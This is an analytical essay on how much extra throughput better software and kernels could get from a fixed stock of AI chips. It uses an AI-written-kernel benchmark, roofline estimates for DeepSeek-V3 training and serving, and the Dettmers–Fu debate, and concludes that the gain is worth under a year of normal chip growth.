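*D2K-Bench* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written kernels with expert ones on B200s. It used 26 tasks for which experts had written fast kernels in projects such as vLLM, SGLang and FlashAttention. The tasks include attention, mixture-of-experts layers, quantization and optimizer updates. Each has several workloads of different sizes. AI agents could compile, test, profile and revise their code over 350 turns without seeing the expert code. In a second set of runs, they also received a written explanation of the expert's design.

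Li and colleagues scored every kernel against the first correct one that another Claude model, Fable 5, had written. On that scale, plain PyTorch scored 0.056 and the expert kernels 2.33. Dividing the published scores by these two gives the figures in the table:

| Kernels written by | Speed relative to PyTorch | Speed relative to experts | The same, with the expert's design explained |
|---|---|---|---|
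| Experts | 42 | 1.00 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48 | 1.15 | 1.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Kimi K3 | 21 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 failed some tasks, and each failure lowered their average by a fixed penalty. The other three models solved all 26.

GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 48 times as fast as PyTorch but only 15% faster than the experts' code. An operator who still runs generic code for a new model could get the 48-fold speedup, while one who already uses the best open kernels would get closer to 15%. The usable gain would be a little higher than 15%, because an engineer could keep whichever kernel was faster on each task, but that gain applies to separate kernels, not to a complete model.

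The comparison also favours the AI systems in some ways. Li and colleagues used one expert implementation for all the workloads in a task, whereas an agent could tailor its kernels to the exact sizes in the test. Production kernels usually have to handle many sizes. The software also kept each agent's fastest version, as measured on the same workloads used for scoring. The expert kernels come from open-source projects, so some may have been in the models' training data. The 15% lead is therefore good evidence that GPT-6 Astra can roughly match published kernels, but weak evidence that it writes better kernels than the best engineers.

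This already makes the shortage of experts less of a constraint. Opus 4.8's runs without the explanation cost about $630 in total, or $24 per task, while METR reported in 2025 that companies often pay human engineers thousands of dollars per kernel. Faster tuning could also reduce the weeks that chips spend running a new model inefficiently. Someone still has to check the kernels in the complete model, because a kernel that passes its own test can corrupt another part of the system.

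Explaining the design helped every model, and Opus 4.8 gained the most, with kernels 1.67 times as fast. This suggests that weaker models do worse partly because they do not find the best algorithm on their own. One task uses Muon, a method for updating a model's weights that repeatedly multiplies a large rectangular matrix, for example 4,096 × 11,008. The obvious program does ten of these multiplications over five steps. The expert version does most of the steps on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices and needs only four multiplications with the large one.

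Li and colleagues found that kernels with this kind of shortcut could finish sooner than the roofline minimum, the time calculated from the hardware's limits and the PyTorch program's arithmetic. That minimum applies only to one way of doing the calculation, so a roofline can show how much time a given algorithm wastes on a chip but cannot rule out gains from a better algorithm.

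## How much headroom a frozen stock of chips leaves

If no new AI chips came into service, better software could still get more work out of the existing ones, up to some limit. Ceilings that account for a chip's arithmetic, memory and network limits are a better starting point for estimating this headroom than the gap between its utilization and 100%. A chip that runs at 7% of its peak arithmetic rate may already be halfway to the limit set by its memory or network.

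### A ceiling for training DeepSeek-V3

The roofline for a single chip compares the time for arithmetic with the time for reading memory. A training run on many servers also needs time to send data between them. If the software overlapped these activities perfectly, a step would take as long as the slowest one. DeepSeek's run on 2,048 H800s is a good example because the company published most of the numbers. The *DeepSeek-V3* series uses formulas of this kind to model the run without a cluster.

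Based on the figures in the section on training runs, the model needs about 250 billion FLOPs per token, and an H800's effective peak for DeepSeek's mixture of FP8 and BF16 is about 1,770 teraFLOP/s. The arithmetic limit is therefore about 7,100 tokens per second per GPU. That peak assumes FP8 runs twice as fast as BF16. *Memory* makes the same assumption but calls it optimistic on Hopper, because the matrix units there cannot apply DeepSeek's fine-grained scale factors and the chip's ordinary cores spend time on them. If the whole model ran at 69% of peak, the best speed of DeepSeek's matrix kernels, the limit would be about 4,900 tokens per second.

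The network sets a lower ceiling. *Expert parallelism*, a page of online notes, counts the traffic between GPUs when each token's vector of 7,168 BF16 numbers travels to eight experts and back. For a sequence of about 4,096 tokens, each GPU sends 468 MB to the experts in every layer and receives as much in return. Over 58 layers, this adds up to 54 GB in the forward pass and another 54 GB in the backward pass, for a total of about 26 MB per token. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, an H800 can in practice send about 40 GB/s to other servers. At that bandwidth, the traffic would have capped training at roughly 1,500 tokens per second per GPU, about the speed DeepSeek reached.

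DeepSeek had more room than that because it cut network traffic. Its router sends each token to at most four servers, which halves the number of copies that cross the network. Sending tokens to the experts in FP8 instead of BF16 removes another quarter of the bytes. This leaves about 10 MB per token and raises the network ceiling to about 4,000 tokens per second.

The run processed 1,542 tokens per second per GPU. Perfect software, including matrix kernels, could have made it at most 2.6 times as fast on that cluster, which would have raised its utilization from 22% to 57% of the effective peak.

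Compressing the results that come back from the experts would raise the ceiling. DeepSeek tried a logarithmic number format for this purpose. In tests on dense models with about 7 billion parameters, a 10-bit version trained about as accurately as BF16, and it would have raised the network ceiling by a third. But Hopper chips were slow at the logarithms and exponentials, and converting to and from the format could add 50 to 100% overhead to communication. DeepSeek did not adopt the format.

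The ceiling also depends on the cluster's network. Each GB300 has an 800-gigabit-per-second network connection, twice as fast as the H800's, and NVLink joins 72 of the GPUs in a rack. Much of the expert traffic can stay inside the rack, so arithmetic is more likely to limit throughput.

### A ceiling for serving it

Mazurek and Schreiber (2025), in *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model*, calculate the decode speed of DeepSeek-V3 from hardware limits. They treat attention and the experts separately, because the two run one after the other and may have different bottlenecks. Each takes as long as the slower of its reading and its arithmetic. With communication overlapped:

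step time = the larger of (attention time + expert time) and communication time

Without overlap, a step takes the sum of the three times, so overlapping can make it almost twice as fast when communication takes about as long as everything else.

Consider a layout that Mazurek and Schreiber attribute to the developers of SGLang, in which 72 GPUs handle decode. Each GPU holds all the attention weights (about 10 GB) and four experts from every layer (another 10 GB in FP8). On an 80 GB chip, this leaves at most 60 GB for KV caches. A conversation of 5,000 tokens needs 350 MB, so about 170 users fit on each GPU. One step then takes:

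| Part of the step | Reading memory | Arithmetic | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 21 ms | 17 ms | – |
| Experts | 3 ms | 4 ms | – |
| Traffic to and from experts | – | – | 42 ms |

With overlap, the step takes 42 milliseconds and each GPU generates about 4,000 tokens per second. Without overlap, the step takes 67 milliseconds and each GPU generates about 2,500. DeepSeek's own service generated 1,850 tokens per second per decode GPU, and each user received 20 to 22 tokens per second. At the ceiling of 4,000, each user would receive about 24. The speeds per user are roughly comparable, so the headroom is about 2.2-fold.

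The true headroom is probably smaller. Mazurek and Schreiber assume the communication library adds no work of its own, but they note that in practice it launches a significant number of kernels. Real traffic also spreads unevenly over the experts.

Attention uses far more of the chip's arithmetic capacity in DeepSeek-V3 than in older models. The simple bound for a decoding step in *Entries for July 14, 2026* omits attention's arithmetic because it is usually small. In DeepSeek-V3, each of the 128 attention heads works on the whole compressed cache, which takes about 240 FLOPs for every byte the chip reads. An H100 becomes compute-bound at 295 FLOPs per byte in BF16, so its matrix units are idle much less during attention than the low overall utilization suggests.

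The speed for a single user has a separate limit. SemiAnalysis puts it at 3,047 tokens per second for GLM-5, based on the 21 GB of weights the model reads per token in NVFP4. In FP8, the limit would be about 1,700, five times the speed TileRT reached. Closing this gap would make answers arrive faster but would not necessarily increase the chips' total output. SemiAnalysis also considers GPUs poorly suited to very low latency.

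### Power as a limit

Moving a number often takes far more energy than computing with it. Widely used estimates from 2016 put a 16-bit multiplication at about 1 picojoule, a read from a small on-chip cache at 10, and a read from off-chip memory at 1,300 to 2,600. The stacked memory on AI chips uses about a quarter as much energy per access as ordinary memory modules, but that is still several hundred times the energy of the multiplication.

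An operator with a fixed number of chips usually has a fixed power supply too. Under continuous load, an H100 has to slow its clock to stay within its power limit. Software cannot raise that limit, but kernels that read less from main memory leave more of the power for arithmetic, so they can speed up even a compute-bound job.

### Dettmers' case that the gains are running out

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, developed widely used methods for running models in 4 and 8 bits. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he writes that he left this field in August 2024 partly because efficiency research was reaching diminishing returns. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, had already extended the argument to hardware.

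Dettmers starts from the physical difficulty of moving data to a chip's arithmetic units. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help memory much less, because larger memories sit further from the units. He writes that designers could easily put 10 exaFLOP/s on a chip, but its memory could not supply enough data to use it.

He argues that GPU performance per cost peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from features that chip makers can add only once. His list includes 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores, high-bandwidth memory, hardware that copies data in the background, 8-bit numbers and 4-bit numbers. He expects any further change of format to trade memory use against computational efficiency. The remaining gains come from better use of whole racks and data centres, such as moving KV caches between chips efficiently, and he expects them to run out in 2026 or 2027.

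The claim about 2018 is too strong if it refers to arithmetic per dollar. Patel and Nishball estimated that a GPU in a GB200 rack costs about 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100. Blackwell GPUs have 2.3 to 2.5 times the H100's peak BF16 throughput, so a dollar buys roughly 1.4 to 1.6 times as much arithmetic even without a shorter number format, which is a slow improvement for two years of development.

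The claim about one-off features holds up better, but software takes years to exploit a new feature. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* says that no open large model had used FP8 for training before DeepSeek-V3, which came out in December 2024, about two years after the first chips with FP8 units. FP4 training is now at a similar stage. Blackwell chips have had FP4 units since 2024, but developers are still working on the loss gap, so owners of these chips could still gain from a feature that Dettmers counts as used up.

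It is too early to judge the date he gives for the end of rack-level gains. New software was still raising the GB300's MLPerf results in 2026, though more slowly on tasks that engineers had already tuned.

Dettmers himself expects some software gains. He thinks an inference program better than vLLM and SGLang would let small operators serve a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic serve theirs. That would help small operators catch up but would not raise the best performance.

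### Fu's case that most of the capacity is unused

Dan Fu, who co-authored the original FlashAttention paper and leads the kernels team at the cloud company Together AI, replied to the essay in December 2025. He and its author debated in January on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). According to Together AI's summary of his argument, large training runs use only about 20% of peak performance, and inference often uses less than 10%. He expects the next tenfold gain to come from better co-design of software and hardware, including FP4 training. He also points out that current models were trained on older chips, so they don't yet show the effect of the newest clusters.

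Together AI sells inference and rents out GPUs, and faster kernels are part of what it offers, so it benefits if customers believe better kernels can get much more throughput from their chips. This is a reason to check Fu's figures, and the main ones can be checked.

His 20% figure for training matches DeepSeek-V3's utilization against the FP8 peak. NVIDIA's 2026 software raised the GB300's utilization on the same model, so part of the gap to peak is recoverable.

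The inference figure is also accurate, but it overstates the headroom. At 1,850 tokens per second and 74 billion FLOPs per token, DeepSeek's decode GPUs ran at about 7% of the H800's FP8 peak, counting only the arithmetic with the model's weights. Reaching the peak would be a 14-fold gain, but the network limits the chips to 4,000 tokens per second, or 15% of the peak, even with perfect software.

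Even in training, an operator who starts at 20% and reaches the practical limit of about 80% gains only a factor of four. A tenfold gain therefore also needs shorter formats, new model designs or new hardware. Fu's argument includes all of these, so it is not a forecast for a fixed stock of chips.

Trask goes much further in *GPU demand is (~1Mx) distorted by efficiency problems which are being solved*. He notes that the cost of reaching a given AI result has fallen about tenfold a year, and concludes that each earlier version was roughly 90% waste. However, part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, as he acknowledges, and part comes from smaller models that can now do what larger ones did. Neither shows that an older model wasted 90% of its chips' time, or that it could run ten times as fast on the same chips.

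### What changes when the stock is frozen

Shorter formats have been a major source of higher peak throughput, but only on chips with hardware units for them. Of the 48-fold rise in peak throughput between the A100 and the GB300, faster BF16 arithmetic accounts for a factor of 8 and the move from BF16 to FP4 for a factor of 6. NVIDIA measured matrix multiplication on Blackwell Ultra chips such as the GB300 at 7 times the speed of Hopper, close to the 7.6-fold ratio between the GB300's FP4 peak and the H100's FP8 peak. Someone who owns only H100s cannot get this gain. Once a fleet trains in FP8 on Hopper or FP4 on Blackwell, changing the format no longer makes its arithmetic faster.

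Even before that point, each shorter format is harder to use fully. The research institute imec calculates in *What is your GPU* that a 16-bit operation on the B200 needs about 280 FLOPs for every byte it reads before arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth limits it. Peak FP4 throughput is four times as high with the same memory bandwidth, so the threshold rises to about 1,125. Shorter numbers make up for this only if the operation's inputs shrink too.

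A freeze would also stop new chips from making old kernels obsolete, as Blackwell did to FlashAttention-2. Instead of rewriting kernels for new chips, engineers could improve the ones that already work well. The gains on an unchanged model would shrink, as they did for the H100 on older MLPerf tasks.

New model designs would still reopen the gap. *Why DeepSeek‑V4's MFU Drops*, from Machine Learning Algorithms & Natural Language Processing, attributes the sharp fall in MFU since developers adopted mixture-of-experts models to parallelism and the difficulty of overlapping communication with computation, not to the small size of the experts. Small matrices can still reduce the speedup from lower precision, however. PyTorch's *Enabling Up to 41% Faster Pre-training* reports that FP8 arithmetic and DeepSeek's communication library together made DeepSeek-V3 train up to 41% faster on B200s, but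 warns that in smaller mixture-of-experts models, converting the numbers can take at least as much time as FP8 saves.

SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance* estimates the work of catching up with DeepSeek-V4 at thousands of engineering hours. Such work mostly restores the efficiency the chips had with the previous model, so it adds little to the headroom.

### Gains that draw on the same idle time

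Several methods fill the same idle units. Suppose a chip's matrix units are busy 40% of the time, and three methods would each raise throughput 1.6-fold if used alone. Multiplying the three gains gives 4.1-fold, but throughput can rise at most 2.5-fold before the units are fully busy.

In inference, larger batches, speculative decoding, wide expert parallelism and overlapped communication all compete in this way. Speculative decoding helps little when the network already limits the chip, because each drafted token must also travel to its experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that multi-token prediction produces answers 1.8 times as fast but slightly lowers total throughput.

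Placing attention and the experts on different GPUs is another way to fill idle units. *MegaScale-Infer*, a blog post about a serving system of that name, reports up to 1.90 times the decode throughput per GPU. The post also estimates that for DBRX, an open mixture-of-experts model, the expert GPUs run at 21% of peak when one group of attention GPUs feeds them and at 82% when four groups do. Bigger batches and speculative decoding then have little idle arithmetic left to use on the expert GPUs.

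In training, the gains from faster kernels, fuller pipelines and overlapped communication also depend on one another. When communication overlaps with arithmetic, a faster kernel shortens a step only until communication takes longer than the arithmetic.

Published totals often don't account for these limits. Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* describes Patel's claim that twofold gains in the model, the kernels and the silicon can combine into a 100-fold gain. That would take almost seven independent doublings. If the chips are frozen, gains from new silicon are unavailable, and gains from the model belong in a separate estimate of algorithmic progress.

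NVIDIA quotes Black Forest Labs as having made its image generator FLUX.2 up to 6.3 times as fast on one B200. The company used NVFP4, compiled code and TeaCache, which reuses results from earlier steps of image generation instead of calculating every step. The speedup therefore combines a shorter number format, better kernels and less arithmetic per image, measured against a baseline that used none of them.

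### An estimate for H100s and B200s

The table below gives a low and a high value for each remaining gain. It assumes an operator who already tunes the fleet's software well, equal quality, and a fixed model, which excludes savings from new model designs. The training figures for the H100 start from DeepSeek's run on H800s, and those for the B200 start from NVIDIA's June 2026 results on the GB300, which has the same architecture.

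| Fleet and work | Source of gain | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, training | Kernels, parallelism and overlap | 1.1 | 2.0 | Low: removing the 10% bubble in DeepSeek-V3's pipeline. High: going from 22% to the 43% of peak that NVIDIA reached with Llama 3 405B |
| H100, training | FP8 attention | 1.0 | 1.1 | Most of the arithmetic is already in FP8 |
| H100, training | Fewer interruptions | 1.0 | 1.15 | Restarts cost the Beam run about a seventh of its output |
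| B200, training | Kernels, parallelism and overlap | 1.3 | 1.6 | Low: the GB300's gain from June to November 2026. High: going from 33% to 54% of peak, the best of the published large runs |
| B200, training | FP4 instead of FP8 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Low: the loss gap cancels the speed-up. High: the measured 1.44-fold gain on GB200s, with no loss gap |
| B200, training | Fewer interruptions | 1.0 | 1.15 | As for the H100 |
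| H100, inference | Kernels, batching, overlap and speculative decoding | 1.0 | 2.0 | Low: the H200's speed on DeepSeek-R1 did not change in four months. High: close to the 2.2-fold ceiling for DeepSeek-V3 |
| H100, inference | 4-bit weights | 1.0 | 1.15 | More memory for KV caches |
| B200, inference | Kernels, batching, overlap and speculative decoding | 1.2 | 2.0 | Low: the GB300's smallest gain in MLPerf over seven months. High: the GB300 reached half its calculated speed on Kimi K3 |
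| B200, inference | FP4 instead of FP8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | A quarter of all tokens still come from FP8 models |

The inference rows combine speculative decoding with batching and overlap because these gains overlap too much to multiply.

Four-bit weights help an H100 much less with DeepSeek-V3 than they did with the 70-billion-parameter model, which barely fit on one chip in FP8. When 72 GPUs share DeepSeek-V3, the weights take up only about 20 GB on each. Storing them in NVFP4 frees about 9 GB, enough for 15% more cache.

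The FP4 figure for B200 inference comes from NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*, which reports 3.0 times the peak inference throughput of FP8 on the same Blackwell hardware. If a quarter of a fleet's tokens came from FP8 models and the rest from FP4 models, the FP8 models would use half of the chip time. Converting them to FP4 would cut the total time by a third and raise output to 1.5 times its current level. The quarter is an assumption, and a fleet already running entirely in FP4 would gain nothing. The loss of quality appears small. NVIDIA reports that after conversion from FP8, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 85% to 84% on MMLU-Pro and rose from 89% to 91% on a mathematics competition.

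The remaining gains multiply, except at the high values for H100 inference. Those two values multiply to 2.3x, but storing weights in fewer bits does not reduce the traffic between chips, so the network still caps the total gain at 2.2x.

| Fleet | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.1 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 2.2 |
| B200 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 3.0 |

The high ends of the ranges require several things to go well at once, while the low ends assume that progress almost stops. A factor between 1.5 and 2 is more likely for a well-run fleet. The evidence for the B200 is weaker because its software is younger and several of its values come from the GB300.

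Operators with poorly tuned software could gain more. NVIDIA's 608 research jobs averaged 248 useful teraFLOP/s per H100, while its tuned Llama 3 405B benchmark reached 851 in FP8. An average job would run 3.4 times as fast if it matched the benchmark, but many jobs cannot because they train small or unusual models. AI-written kernels should make it cheaper to close part of this gap, since the best AI systems now roughly match published expert kernels.

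### Headroom in months of normal growth

The total supply of AI compute has been growing much faster than software improves existing chips. According to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030*, the compute used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year. Training compute can grow faster than the installed stock, because developers can also use a larger share of the chips or train for longer. More recently, the headline of an iXBT article on Epoch AI's chip index gave a 4.6-fold rise in the combined capacity of AI chips in a year.

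A software gain can be converted into the time that normal growth would take to deliver the same increase:

months = 12 × ln(gain) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

| Software gain | At 4-fold growth a year | At 4.6-fold | At 2-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.5 months | 3.2 months | 7 months |
| 2.0 | 6 months | 5.5 months | 12 months |
| 2.5 | 8 months | 7 months | 16 months |
| 3.0 | 9.5 months | 8.6 months | 19 months |
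| 3.4 (average research job to tuned benchmark) | 10.6 months | 9.6 months | 21 months |

Even in the most favourable case, all the remaining headroom is therefore worth less than a year of new chips at recent growth rates. It would be worth more if chip production had already slowed before the freeze, as the two-fold column shows.

Using this headroom would also take time. At the H100's pace on GPT-3 training, a twofold gain takes about three years. If the supply of compute grew fourfold a year, it would grow more than 50-fold over the same period. Better tools might let engineers reach the limit sooner, but they would not raise it.
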